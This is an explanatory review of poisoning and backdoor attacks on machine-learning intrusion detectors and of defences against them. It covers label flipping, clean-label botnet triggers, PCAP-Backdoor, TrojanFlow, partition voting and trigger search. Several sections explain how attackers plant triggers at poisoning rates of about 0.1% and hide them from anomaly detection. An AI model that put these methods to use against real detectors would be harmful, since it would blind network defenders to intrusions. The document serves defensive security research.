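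An attacker who can change only labels can also do a lot of damage to a linear classifier. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes work from 2011 in which carefully chosen flips harmed even SVMs trained to resist errors. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) chose flips one at a time. At each step, they tested flipping each remaining label, retrained the classifier for each test and kept the flip that caused the highest validation loss. With 100 training rows, choosing 20 flips requires training the classifier 1,810 times. Those 20 flips multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer diagnoses, 6.0 on digits and 4.5 on spam.

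The one-class SVM, an anomaly detector that draws a boundary around normal data, is also vulnerable to distant points. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, trained such detectors on the system calls of individual machines and added malicious samples to the supposedly normal training data. The samples farthest from the boundary did the most harm. Adding fewer than one of these for every ten normal samples could reduce accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing on a balanced test.

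### Local majorities in trees

Extreme values affect a decision tree no more than other values on the same side of a split. A test for whether a source has opened more than 20 connections treats 21 and 21,000 the same. The damage from corrupted data depends on how many of the rows on each side of a test have wrong labels.

In the earlier example of ten flows, the tree tested the number of connections first because that split had the lower Gini impurity. Suppose an attacker relabels two of the five attacks, both long flows with many connections, as harmless.

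| First test | Impurity with correct labels | Impurity after two flips |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 connections | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Duration | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The tree now tests duration first, because all five long flows are labelled "harmless". The two flips have also reversed the majority among flows with many connections, from four labelled "attack" and one "harmless" to two "attack" and three "harmless". Two flips are 20% of this dataset, but even when a dataset has millions of rows, the ends of a deep tree's branches may hold only a few rows each, so a few flips could reverse a majority there too.

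A random forest applies bagging to trees, usually with a random choice of features at each test, and takes a majority vote. If each of 25 trees misjudged a flow with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 0.04% of the time. Real trees share much of their training data, so their errors are correlated and the majority is wrong more often. Voting helps most against scattered label flips. If the attacker relabels every example of one exploit, nearly all the trees will learn the same mistake.

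In gradient boosting, each new tree is fitted to the errors that remain. In principle this should make it more vulnerable to flipped labels than a random forest, because it cannot distinguish a flipped label from a real error.

### Networks that memorise

A neural network can learn wrong labels as exceptions. A mislabelled row has a high loss, so it strongly affects the weight updates until the network fits it. A large network has enough spare capacity to fit such rows while hardly changing its output for other traffic. It is then most likely to misclassify new flows that resemble the mislabelled rows.

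Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so stopping training early can limit the damage from scattered flipped labels. It helps less if the flipped labels mark a whole type of attack as harmless, because the error is then a common pattern too.

### Three comparisons on network data

In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (April 2026), Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues compared a random forest, gradient boosting, a deep neural network and logistic regression on traffic from Internet of Things (IoT) devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, as a linear SVM does, and converts it into a probability. The three datasets, CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT, each had between 1 million and 2.2 million rows.

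Label flipping did the most damage of the four kinds of poisoning tested, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy, and the two tree ensembles lost less, though still a notable amount. Altering the features of attacks to imitate harmless traffic did serious harm only on the CICIoT2023 dataset, again mainly to logistic regression and the neural network. Artificial outliers had milder effects.

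Wulnye and colleagues don't state what share of the labels they flipped, so it is hard to judge how alarming a 40% loss is. It would be remarkable at a poisoning rate of 5% and unsurprising at 50%. They also don't say whether the test labels stayed clean. If some were flipped, even a perfect classifier would have lost accuracy.

Accuracy is a doubtful measure here as well. With clean CICIoT2023 data, the random forest had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 of only 74.24%, and gradient boosting had 99.06% and 71.06%. The study doesn't report class sizes, but a gap like this usually means that a few classes are very common and the classifier does badly on rare ones. If the F1 is an average over the dataset's 33 types of attack and harmless traffic, a classifier that was perfect on 25 of these classes and useless on the other nine would also score about 74%. Poisoning could make such a classifier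 fail on several more types of attack with hardly any change in accuracy.

In *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023) flipped 20% of the labels at random and, in a separate test, flipped the labels of rows close to a classifier's decision boundary. They name KDD Cup 1999 as their dataset, but their 125,973 training records match the training set of NSL-KDD, its cleaned-up successor. XGBoost in the table is a widely used gradient-boosting program.

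| Classifier | Accuracy, clean labels | 20% random flips | Flips near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.8% | 87.0% | 54.9% |
| SVM | 84.7% | 84.8% | 56.9% |
| Random forest | 82.5% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| XGBoost | 82.9% | 86.2% | 84.0% |

Butt and colleagues' figures show that three of the four models became slightly more accurate under random flipping, although the researchers write that it made every model significantly worse. They ran each model once per condition, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Under random flips, the F1 score of their eight-layer neural network fell from 0.86 to 0.84 on normal traffic and from 0.87 to 0.85 on attacks.

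The flips near the boundary had a much clearer effect. The poisoned SVM had a recall of 100% and a precision of 56.9%, the same as its accuracy, which means it labelled every flow an attack. Logistic regression did even worse. An operator would notice either failure within minutes, so the poisoning is in practice an availability attack. The tree ensembles were barely affected.

Poisoning affected tree ensembles less than linear classifiers in both studies, which is consistent with how each type of model learns. The neural network was among the most affected models in the 2026 study but lost very little performance in the 2023 study. Different data and an unknown poisoning rate make it impossible to tell why.

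Neural anomaly detectors are trained without labels on traffic presumed to be normal, so an attack in the training data has the same effect as one whose label has been flipped to normal. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested six of these detectors with up to 12% attack traffic in the training data. The simplest is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each traffic record to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. It reconstructs familiar traffic well, so a large reconstruction error indicates an anomaly. If the training data contains attacks, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct them too.

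| Detector | F1 on KDD Cup data: clean, then 12% attacks | F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: clean, then 12% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 93.8, 69.9 | 63.0, 42.0 |
| DAGMM (autoencoder with a density estimate) | 93.8, 40.7 | 41.7, 15.9 |
| DUAD (autoencoder that reselects its training data) | 96.6, 88.0 | 67.5, 43.7 |
| DSEBM (energy-based model) | 96.7, 92.5 | 32.9, 31.8 |
| ALAD (generative adversarial network) | 94.7, 82.6 | 49.5, 35.0 |
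| NeuTraLAD (learned transformations) | 93.7, 81.7 | 61.7, 24.8 |

These figures are averages over 20 runs, which makes them more reliable than those from 2023. They also somewhat overstate performance, because Nkashama and colleagues used labelled test data to set the best alert threshold for each detector. DUAD repeatedly clusters its training data and keeps the part that looks most normal. On NSL-KDD this protected it almost completely, with an F1 of 91.7 on clean data and 91.5 when 12% of the training data were attacks. It failed on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a newer dataset in which some attacks look much like ordinary traffic. DSEBM's score barely changed on that dataset, but it was already low with clean training data.

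At only 1% contamination, when all of the added traffic came from a botnet, the autoencoder's overall F1 fell from 63 to 53 and it no longer detected any botnet traffic. With a random mixture of attacks at 5%, it raised more false alarms but caught slightly more of certain attacks. An attacker who wants to hide one kind of intrusion therefore needs much less poisoned data than these contamination rates suggest.

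### Correcting labels by their neighbours

If a flow is labelled "harmless" but nearly all similar flows are attacks, the label is probably wrong. Paudice and colleagues based a defence called label sanitising on this idea. For each training row, their program finds the k most similar rows and their most common label. If the share of these neighbours with that label reaches a threshold, the program gives the row the same label. For example, if eight of a row's ten nearest neighbours are labelled as attacks and the threshold is 50%, the program labels the row as an attack.

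Sanitising should work well against the most damaging flips, which tend to be far from the boundary and surrounded by correctly labelled rows. With 20% of the labels flipped, sanitising brought the error on the cancer and spam data back to about its level before the attack, and the error on digits to only slightly above it. With no attack, sanitising made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels near the boundary. A threshold close to 50% protected best against heavy poisoning but raised the error most on clean data.

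Paudice and colleagues chose the number of neighbours using validation data that the attacker could not alter. They call this trusted set small, but it had 100 rows, as many as the training set. A defender with that much trusted data could consider simply training on it.

Network traffic causes two further difficulties for this defence. Many flows are nearly identical, so an attacker who inserts 20 copies of a mislabelled flow gives each copy 19 neighbours with the same wrong label. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated points for future work. With rare attacks, the defence can instead change correct labels. If a dataset contains only four examples of a break-in and they resemble normal sessions, most of their ten nearest neighbours will be harmless, and the program will relabel the break-ins as harmless, as an attacker would want.

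Zhang and colleagues cleaned the system-call data for their one-class SVM with DBSCAN, a clustering method that keeps points in dense regions and discards isolated ones. In their tests, a point was in a dense region if it had at least 100 others within a distance of 0.3, or if it was close to such a point. Accuracy after cleaning was close to its original value or higher. If the data form more than one cluster, the software raises an alarm and leaves the decision to an expert. That is sensible for a single program's system calls, but traffic from a whole network would probably form many clusters even without an attack.

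### Votes that a few points cannot change

Partition voting limits the effect of poisoned data left in the training set, whereas sanitising tries to find it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each and let the classifiers vote on every new input. Since each training row is in only one part, adding or removing a row can change at most one vote.

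This holds only if a new row can't push other rows into different parts. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each row to a part using only a number that a hash function calculates from the row's content. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.

Suppose a defender trains 250 detectors in this way, and 170 of them label a flow "attack" while 80 label it "harmless". Each vote that changes sides narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 changes the result is 126 to 124, still "attack". A 45th makes it 125 to 125. If ties count as "harmless", the verdict is certain to survive any 44 added or removed training rows, whatever they contain. If ties count as "attack", it survives 45. The general rule is

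guaranteed number of changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down,

with one subtracted from the gap first if the winner would lose a tie.

A flipped label counts as two changes, because it removes the old row and adds a new one, possibly in a different part, so the guarantee of 44 changes covers only 22 flips. Levine and Feizi have a second version, for attackers who can alter only labels, that ignores the label when assigning rows. Each flip then affects one part, and the same vote would be safe against 44 flips. Each classifier can also learn from the features of the whole dataset, although it uses the labels of only its own part.

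They tested both versions on images. The table shows how many changes the verdict could withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Image dataset | Added or removed images | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | over 500 | over 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 9 | over 300 |

The 600 flipped digit labels are 1% of the total, and the classifier's accuracy was still above 93%. The guarantee for added images is much weaker on harder tasks, because classifiers trained on small parts of the data make more mistakes and the votes are closer.

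The guarantee is unusual because it covers every possible attack within the limit, including those nobody has thought of. A random forest's vote has no such guarantee, because its trees are trained on overlapping samples and one poisoned row can affect many of them. But the guarantee is only that poisoning will not change the verdict, so the detectors will still miss any intrusion they would have missed without poisoning.

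The guarantee is weak for network traffic. Even a unanimous vote of 250 detectors is guaranteed to withstand at most 125 changes to the training set, however large the set is. In a million flows, that is 0.0125%, and an attacker can open 125 connections in seconds. More partitions would raise the limit but leave each detector with less data, which would affect the detection of rare attacks first. The commonly used 10% sample of the KDD training data contains only about 50 user-to-root records, so at least 200 of the 250 detectors would train on no examples of these attacks and would probably outvote the rest.

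A defender could assign flows to partitions by source address instead. All the traffic from one address would then affect only one detector, and the guarantee would cover a certain number of poisoned addresses rather than poisoned flows. This would hinder an attacker with a handful of machines, but not one with a botnet of thousands.

A better method may not improve these limits much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition voting to obtain stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If a detector needs 4,000 clean flows and the defender has a million, the limit would be about 250 poisoned flows. If the conjecture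 holds, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its classifiers learn from as little data as possible. The conjecture is unproven in general, but it gives defenders a reason to look for detectors that need fewer examples.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee from partition voting also covers inputs that carry a backdoor trigger, as long as the trigger would not have fooled the classifiers without poisoning.

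## Hidden triggers in botnet classifiers: the 2023 network flow experiments

An operator who tests a retrained classifier on fresh traffic will probably notice if label flipping has ruined it. A backdoor is much harder to notice, because the model errs only when the trigger is present. Ariffin et al. (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested both attacks on one detector. When they mislabeled every example in its store of old traffic, the detector's performance collapsed. When they instead planted a backdoor in that store, using packet timing as the trigger, overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but the detector classified 95% to 100% of the flows with the trigger as harmless.

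A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a training set has 100,000 rows, and one unusual combination of feature values occurs in only three of them, two from a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under one operator's control) and one harmless. An attacker adds 100 harmless rows with that combination, a poisoning rate of about 0.1%. Now 101 of the 103 rows with that combination are harmless, so a decision tree that isolates it will label it harmless.

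On a test set with 1,000 botnet rows, the clean detector caught 950 and raised 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.950. If two of those 950 rows happen to have the combination, the poisoned detector catches 948 and F1 falls to 0.949, a drop too small for anyone to investigate. But a botnet operator who produces the combination on purpose can get past the detector nearly every time.

The example leaves out the difficulty of making the model learn the combination. If the model already classifies the added rows as harmless because of other features, their loss is close to zero and it learns almost nothing from them. The pattern therefore has to involve features that the model uses to recognise attacks.

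### What the attacker can and can't do

Severi and colleagues designed their attack for someone with no access to the labels or the training process. This attacker controls one or a few machines on the network and can open new connections from them. The connections do no harm, so the defender correctly labels them "harmless" and trains on them.

The attacker also has a small sample of traffic that resembles the defender's training data, and knows which features the classifier uses. Both assumptions seem plausible. Someone who controls a machine inside a network can record some of its traffic, and many detectors compute similar statistics from the same few monitoring tools.

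The attacker then has to find out which features matter most. If he can query the defender's model, he can use SHAP, a method based on game theory that estimates how much each feature contributed to a verdict. Otherwise he can train his own decision tree on his sample and rank the features by their importance in the tree, using Gini impurity or a similar measure called entropy. The second method worked well enough in the experiments that the attacker didn't need access to the defender's model.

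### From a row of numbers to real connections

An attacker who knows the influential features must still generate real traffic that gives them the right values. This step is hardly needed with images, because their features are pixels and an attacker can set each one separately.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave the first general account of the difficulty. They studied evasion, with Android malware as their main case, but the same reasoning applies to poisoning. Write x for the original features and δ for the change that the attacker would like to make. When he changes the real object, he gets

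new features = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the side effects, the changes to other features that come with the change he wanted. He usually can't calculate η in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues also list four conditions that a real attack has to meet. The attacker must be able to make the change at all, the altered object must still do its job, the alteration must survive any automatic clean-up, and the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.

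Suppose a 30-second window contains three connections of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 bytes, so the total is 6,000 and the maximum is 3,000. An attacker wants to raise the maximum to 50,000. Changing only that number in the feature table would describe an impossible window, because the maximum can't exceed the total. He has to add a connection of 50,000 bytes, which also raises the total to 56,000, the number of connections to four and the number of packets by at least 30 or so, whether or not those changes help him.

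An attacker planting a backdoor faces this problem twice, because the trigger must appear in both harmless traffic and the botnet's traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues note that adding the same thing to two different objects can have different side effects. If the botnet's window already contains 200,000 bytes, the extra connection brings the total to 250,000 instead of 56,000. The maximum is 50,000 in both cases, as long as none of the botnet's own connections is larger. A trigger based on maximums is therefore presumably more reliable than one based on totals.

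Severi and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by starting from real traffic. They first choose ideal values for the influential features, towards the top of the usual range because their attacker can only add connections. They then search the attacker's sample for a real row close to these values and use the connections that produced it as the trigger. The match is only approximate, but the row already includes the side effects because all of its values come from real traffic.

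This makes their results more convincing than those of experiments that edit the feature table directly. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on real objects can exist only if a corresponding attack on the features exists, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial detectors, concludes that success rates measured in feature space systematically overestimate what is possible with real traffic. The trigger in the 2023 experiments is a set of entries in Zeek's connection log, which are much closer to real traffic than a row of features but still aren't the packets themselves.

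### Results on CTU-13 and other data

The main test used CTU-13, a public collection of botnet recordings from the Czech Technical University in Prague. The task was to recognise windows containing traffic from the Neris botnet. Severi and colleagues poisoned two classifiers, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network, and averaged each result over five runs. They counted the attack as successful only on botnet windows that a clean model would have caught.

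The attack success rate was up to 70% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and up to 95% at 1%. F1 fell by less than 0.037 on average, compared with a clean model trained in the same way. A defender could see a loss of 0.037 by comparing the two models, but has only the poisoned one. If its F1 were, say, 0.91, the defender would have no particular reason to expect 0.95.

These success rates are the best cases. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, repeated the attack on boosted trees and reported averages over five runs and two ways of ranking the features.

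| Poisoning rate | Average attack success rate, boosted trees |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% |
| 1% | 88.5% |
| 2% | 85.8% |
| 5% | 79.9% |

An attacker can't tell in advance which ranking will work best, so the averages are probably a better guide to the results to expect. Even on average, half of the botnet's windows get past the classifier when 0.1% of the training rows are poisoned. Poisoning more than 0.5% adds very little, so a careful attacker has no reason to make the campaign more conspicuous by doing so.

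Poisoning 0.1% of a training set can take very little traffic. In a set of 200,000 rows, that is 200 windows of 30 seconds each, which one machine could fill in under two hours. Høyheim and colleagues later planted a backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, but their attacker could also falsify labels.

The attack was much weaker when Severi and colleagues trained the classifier on rows compressed by an autoencoder instead of the statistics themselves. The attack success rate was only 6.6% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but 63.4% at 10%. A likely reason for the weaker attack is that every compressed number mixes many of the original features, which dilutes a pattern in a few of them. In the example above, 10% means 20,000 windows, or about a week of continuous activity from a machine that fills one window at a time. Compression offers some protection and is easy for the defender to try, but an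 attacker with a week and more than one machine could still reach that rate.

The group also tested the attack on traffic from another botnet, Ares, in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, and on two tasks unrelated to intrusions, telling file transfers from video and telling chat from video. The backdoors worked there too, which suggests that the weakness comes from classifying flows by summary statistics and isn't peculiar to Neris or to one old recording.

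### Hiding the trigger

The simplest version of the trigger copies all the chosen connections, including some that contribute nothing to the influential features. Anyone reading the log might find these odd, so Severi and colleagues tried two ways of making the trigger less conspicuous.

The first is to cut the trigger down to the smallest run of consecutive connections that still gives the right values. This shorter version followed the same trend as the full trigger, with a lower average success rate. The attacker makes fewer connections, but the poisoned rows can still look unlike the rest of the harmless traffic.

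The second keeps the values that the trigger needs and generates the rest with a Bayesian network, a model of which quantities depend on which others, so that they resemble harmless traffic. The model might learn, for example, that a given service usually goes with certain ports, and that the number of bytes depends on the number of packets. Severi and colleagues compared the generated triggers with the original traffic using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and found that they stayed close.

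They also tested whether a defender could find the poisoned rows with an isolation forest, a standard anomaly-detection method. It builds many trees, each of which repeatedly chooses a random feature and splits the data at a random value. An unusual row ends up alone after only a few splits, while a typical row takes many. The F1 for identifying poisoned rows was below 0.02. For example, suppose 100 rows in 100,000 are poisoned and the forest flags 1,000 rows, ten of them poisoned. Precision is then 1%, recall is 10%, and F1 is 0.018.

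The number of features, about 1,100 per row in these experiments, helps explain this failure. If the trigger is visible in four of them, a random split uses one of those four about once in 275 times, and a row that passes through eight splits has about a 3% chance of meeting one that does. On the other 97% of paths, the poisoned row can look like other traffic.

Harmless traffic is also so varied that many of its rows are odder than the poisoned ones. The poisoned rows resemble each other, so even a split on the right feature tends to leave them in a group instead of isolating one. The defence that the group proposed in 2024 is based on this resemblance. Clustering the rows labelled harmless on only the four most influential features gathers most of the poisoned ones together.

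Severi and colleagues acknowledge that the connections they generate may break protocol rules. The Bayesian network learns which values tend to occur together, but not the rules for opening and closing a connection, so it can produce log entries that no real connection would. A defender could check for such entries without machine learning. An attacker could correct them, but changing some of the generated values might make the traffic blend in less well.

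The 2024 paper adds a more serious qualification, which is that the generated trigger often fooled the neural network even without poisoning. This is evasion, so a high success rate for this combination is weak evidence of a backdoor. Severi and colleagues therefore left it out of their tests of the defence. Any experiment of this kind needs a control in which the trigger is tested on a clean model.

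### PCAP-Backdoor: one device's packets

Chathoth and Lee (2025) worked with packets instead of log entries in *PCAP-Backdoor*, which is named after the usual file format for recorded packets. In their scenario, a defender collects training traffic from other people's devices, and the attacker contributes harmless, correctly labelled recordings from one of them. The defender takes the attack traffic from sources he trusts. The attacker knows which features the detector uses but has no access to the model or to the software that computes the features.

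The trigger is a short burst of extra packets. The detector's 115 features are mostly running statistics about the traffic from each address and between pairs of addresses, such as the mean and standard deviation of packet sizes. A burst shifts many of them at once. The attacker adds the same kind of burst to harmless traffic before training and to attack traffic later, relying on the statistics to shift in a similar way both times rather than aiming for exact values as in the 2023 experiments. Bursts with more packets made the attack more successful, and features based on packet size were the most vulnerable.

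Chathoth and Lee tried to make the result look ordinary in Wireshark, a program that network staff use to read packet recordings. Carelessly inserted packets set off warnings about reused ports or replies to data that nobody sent, but the finished version set off none.

The researchers tested the attack on recordings from an industrial control system and nine Internet of Things devices. They compared it with flipping the labels of attack traffic until the detector let every attack through.

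| Type of attack | Success of PCAP-Backdoor with 2% of the data poisoned | Labels flipped to pass every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus flooding | 98% | 60% |
| TCP SYN flooding | 82% | 45% |
| Man in the middle | 78% | 40% |
| ICMP flooding | 97% | 35% |
| Mirai botnet | 39% | 80% |
| Fuzzing | 92% | 15% |
| ARP | 98% | 40% |
| Wiretapping | 95% | 35% |

The comparison makes the backdoor look a little better than it should, because the attacks in the two columns had different goals. Label flipping had to make the detector miss every attack without using a trigger, while the backdoor had to work only on attacks that contained its trigger, and its success rate on those was still below 100%. But label flipping required changing at least 15% of the labels, and usually 35% or more, so the difference in goals is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

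The result for Mirai is the weakest. Chathoth and Lee think each device contributed too few packets to that part of the data. Poisoning traffic from all the devices helped, and so did sending the trigger packets closer together. Their claim that 1% or less is enough seems fair for several attacks but not for this one. In a separate test with 10% of the data poisoned, neural networks of several designs remained at least 99% accurate on ordinary traffic.

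These results warrant caution for two reasons. Chathoth and Lee inserted the packets into recordings, so they could also write the other machine's replies, whereas on a live network that machine generates its own. They also don't report how often the burst alone would get an attack past a clean model. The features are averages, and padding an attack with ordinary-looking packets changes those averages whether or not anyone has poisoned the training data. Some of the success may therefore be evasion, as with the generated triggers on the neural network.

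They also tried to detect the backdoor with activation clustering, which groups inputs by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. If the model labels harmless traffic and triggered attacks as benign for different reasons, the two should form separate clusters, but the triggered attacks were spread over both clusters the method found.

### TrojanFlow: control of the training

In *TrojanFlow*, Ning, Xin and Wu (2022) assumed a much more powerful attacker, who trains the classifier and supplies it to the victim. The attacker therefore has complete control of the labels, the data and the training procedure, which Severi and colleagues considered unlikely. The victim tests the classifier's accuracy before using it.

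TrojanFlow's classifier takes the sizes of 256 consecutive packets as input. Ning and colleagues point out that a trigger for such a model faces constraints that image triggers don't. It can't damage the data the packets carry or noticeably slow the connection. It also has to work on any stretch of the traffic, because the attacker doesn't know where the victim's recording will begin.

They trained a second neural network, the generator, to design a separate trigger for each flow. It can only make packets larger, up to the network's limit of 1,514 bytes. The two networks take turns in training. The classifier's loss is

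(loss on clean flows with their true labels) + (loss on altered flows with the attacker's label),

and the generator's loss is the same sum plus λ × (size of the alterations), where λ sets how much a small trigger is worth. The generator looks for the smallest change that the classifier will notice, and the classifier learns to notice whatever the generator produces.

The resulting triggers added zero or one byte to each packet, increasing traffic by 0.02%. In tests on ten applications such as Skype and Netflix, the attack success rate was 99.6% to 99.8%, and accuracy on clean traffic was 97.6% to 98.3%, depending on the type of network. By comparison, the fixed trigger used by Ning and colleagues, a block of full-sized packets at the end of the flow, increased traffic by 9.2% and succeeded only about 12% of the time, partly because random slicing often cut it off. Five backdoor detection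 methods also failed against TrojanFlow because they search for a single pattern that works on every input, which TrojanFlow doesn't have.

However, a change of one byte per packet seems fragile. Some encryption pads packets to a multiple of a fixed block size, which would erase most one-byte differences or turn them into much larger ones. This problem falls under the automatic clean-up condition on Pierazzi and colleagues' list. The tests covered recognizing applications and VPN traffic, so they don't show how well the method would hide a botnet.

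| | Severi and colleagues (2023) | PCAP-Backdoor | TrojanFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | New connections from one machine or a few | Harmless recordings from one device | The whole training process |
| Control of labels | No | No | Yes |
| What he has to know | The features, and a small sample of similar traffic | The features | Everything, since he builds the model |
| Poisoned data | 0.1% to 1% of training rows | 2% in the main test | 20% of the flows in other classes |
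| Attack success rate | Up to 70% at 0.1%, up to 95% at 1% | 39% to 98% | 99.6% to 99.8% |
| Tested on | Botnets and applications | Attacks on industrial and household devices | Applications and VPN traffic |

The success rates rise with the attacker's access, but TrojanFlow's near-perfect rate is the least relevant to an organisation that trains its own detector, because that organisation never gives an outsider control of the training. The other two attacks only require adding traffic to the training data, which the organisation has to collect from somewhere. An attacker who can only add traffic needs a pattern that an ordinary training process will learn without his help, so he has to use features the model already depends on. Defenders can therefore look for the trigger in those features.

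## Finding and removing a backdoor after training: the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 study of 2026

A defender often can't tell whether a trained detector contains a backdoor, or which features its trigger uses. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in their own detector and then tried to locate and remove them. Removal worked well in most of their tests, but their method for locating the trigger is less reliable than they claim.

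### A backdoor from about 130 flows

The detector was a neural network with five hidden layers of 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32 neurons. It was trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which has about 16.2 million flows. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the traffic comes from a simulated organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers, which 50 other machines attacked.

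Spelter and colleagues trained on 80% of their data, which would be almost 13 million flows if they kept nearly all of the dataset. At that size, their lowest headline poisoning rate, 0.001%, would mean altering about 130 flows.

The effect of poisoning 130 flows, or 0.001%, depends on the attack and on the feature that carries the trigger. In one series of tests with password guessing, the attack success rate was 28% at 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%, which is still only about 650 flows in 13 million. A password guesser makes many connections, so a backdoor that hides 28% of them is of little use to him. The claim that 0.001% is enough for a highly effective backdoor is therefore true only for some combinations of attack and trigger feature.

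The trigger worked best in timing features, such as the longest gap between packets and the total of the gaps between packets in one direction. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 calls these gaps inter-arrival times. Averaged over four kinds of attack, triggers in these features achieved nearly the highest possible success at very low poisoning rates. Triggers in packet rates needed many more altered flows.

Spelter and colleagues attribute this to what the features mean but don't give a mechanism. One likely reason is that packet rates already vary enormously. Two packets sent 10 microseconds apart give a flow a rate of 200,000 packets per second, so an odd rate doesn't stand out much. Attack tools, however, tend to keep a regular rhythm, which would make an unusual total gap between packets easier for the network to detect.

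Triggers that combined two features worked even better, since a pair of values can be very rare even if each value is common. The forward packet rate and the overall packet rate were both weak triggers alone, but together they brought the average success rate close to 100% even at the lowest poisoning rates tested.

### Could anyone send these flows?

Two values can also be impossible together, because many of the more than 80 features that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity lists for each flow depend on one another. If someone changes a flow's duration in the table from 4 seconds to 40 without changing the other values, the listed packet rate will be ten times too high.

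A sender has some control over timing, since he can pause between packets or hold a connection open, but this changes the duration, the rates and several inter-arrival times at once. The backward inter-arrival times also depend on when the other machine replies. Spelter and colleagues altered one or two features and describe no step that turns the altered rows back into packets, whereas the clean-label attacks on botnet classifiers took their triggers from real connections. Some of the altered rows probably match no flow that anyone could send, which may partly explain why so few of them were enough.

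The experiment therefore fits an attacker who tampers with a published dataset better than one who sends traffic to a network. The first attacker must still put the trigger into a real attack later, where the dependent features will change too, and it is unclear whether the backdoor would still work. Apruzzese et al. criticise most papers on attacks against network intrusion detectors for not discussing how realistic the attacks are. That criticism applies here, but it matters less for the defence, because a detector that responds to impossible rows is still useful for testing a method of finding backdoors.

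### Changing one feature at a time

The search for the trigger needs only the finished model and a sample of attacks that the model catches. A program changes one feature in all of these flows, leaves every other feature alone, and counts how many the model now classifies as harmless:

success rate = attacks now classified as harmless / attacks tested.

The program can change a feature by adding the same amount to it in every flow, setting it to the same value in every flow, or replacing it with values drawn from harmless flows. For each feature, it looks for the smallest change that makes the success rate reach a chosen level, such as 80%.

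Programs that search for triggers in image classifiers usually vary all the pixels together. Spelter and colleagues found that this did not work well on network flows, whose features have very different scales and meanings. Searching one feature at a time also takes little computation. With 80 features, three ways of changing each, 20 candidate values and 1,000 sample attacks, the model has to make 4.8 million classifications, which a network of this size can do quickly.

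The search alone is not enough to identify the trigger, because a detector without a backdoor can also be very sensitive to certain features. When the trigger was in the backward packet rate, that feature ranked only 21st in the list of smallest changes, with a change of 4.0 in scaled units and a success rate of 98.7%. The standard deviation of the forward inter-arrival times ranked first, and changing it by 0.48 made the detector classify 80.4% of attacks as harmless. An analyst working down the list would have investigated 20 features without the trigger before reaching the right one.

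### Comparing with a reference model

To separate the backdoor from this ordinary sensitivity, Spelter and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture by knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the behaviour of an existing one. They used a small trusted set of flows for this training. If none of those flows contains the trigger, the new model does not learn the original model's response to it, so the backdoor should not carry over.

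They then ran the same search on both models and compared two results for each feature: the smallest change that fools the model, and the highest success rate. Write a for a feature's difference in smallest change, divided by the largest such difference for any feature, and b for its difference in success rate, divided in the same way. The score is

(a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3.

When the trigger was in the flow duration, that feature had the largest difference in smallest change, so a = 1. Its success rates differed by 0.1625, compared with 0.1850 for the feature with the largest such difference, so b = 0.88. The score is (1 + 0.88 + 1.33) / 3 = 1.07.

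| Feature with the trigger | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | Flow duration, 1.070 | Shortest active period, 0.667 | Standard deviation of inter-arrival times, 0.527 |
| Total backward inter-arrival time | Backward packet rate, 0.914 | Total backward inter-arrival time, 0.889 | Longest backward inter-arrival time, 0.667 |

Flow duration ranked first by a clear margin when it was poisoned. The backward packet rate also ranked first when it carried the trigger, with a score of 0.986, up from 21st place. But the poisoned backward inter-arrival time ranked second, behind an unpoisoned feature. This contradicts Spelter and colleagues' statement that the poisoned feature scored significantly higher than the others in every scenario and that the separation was unambiguous.

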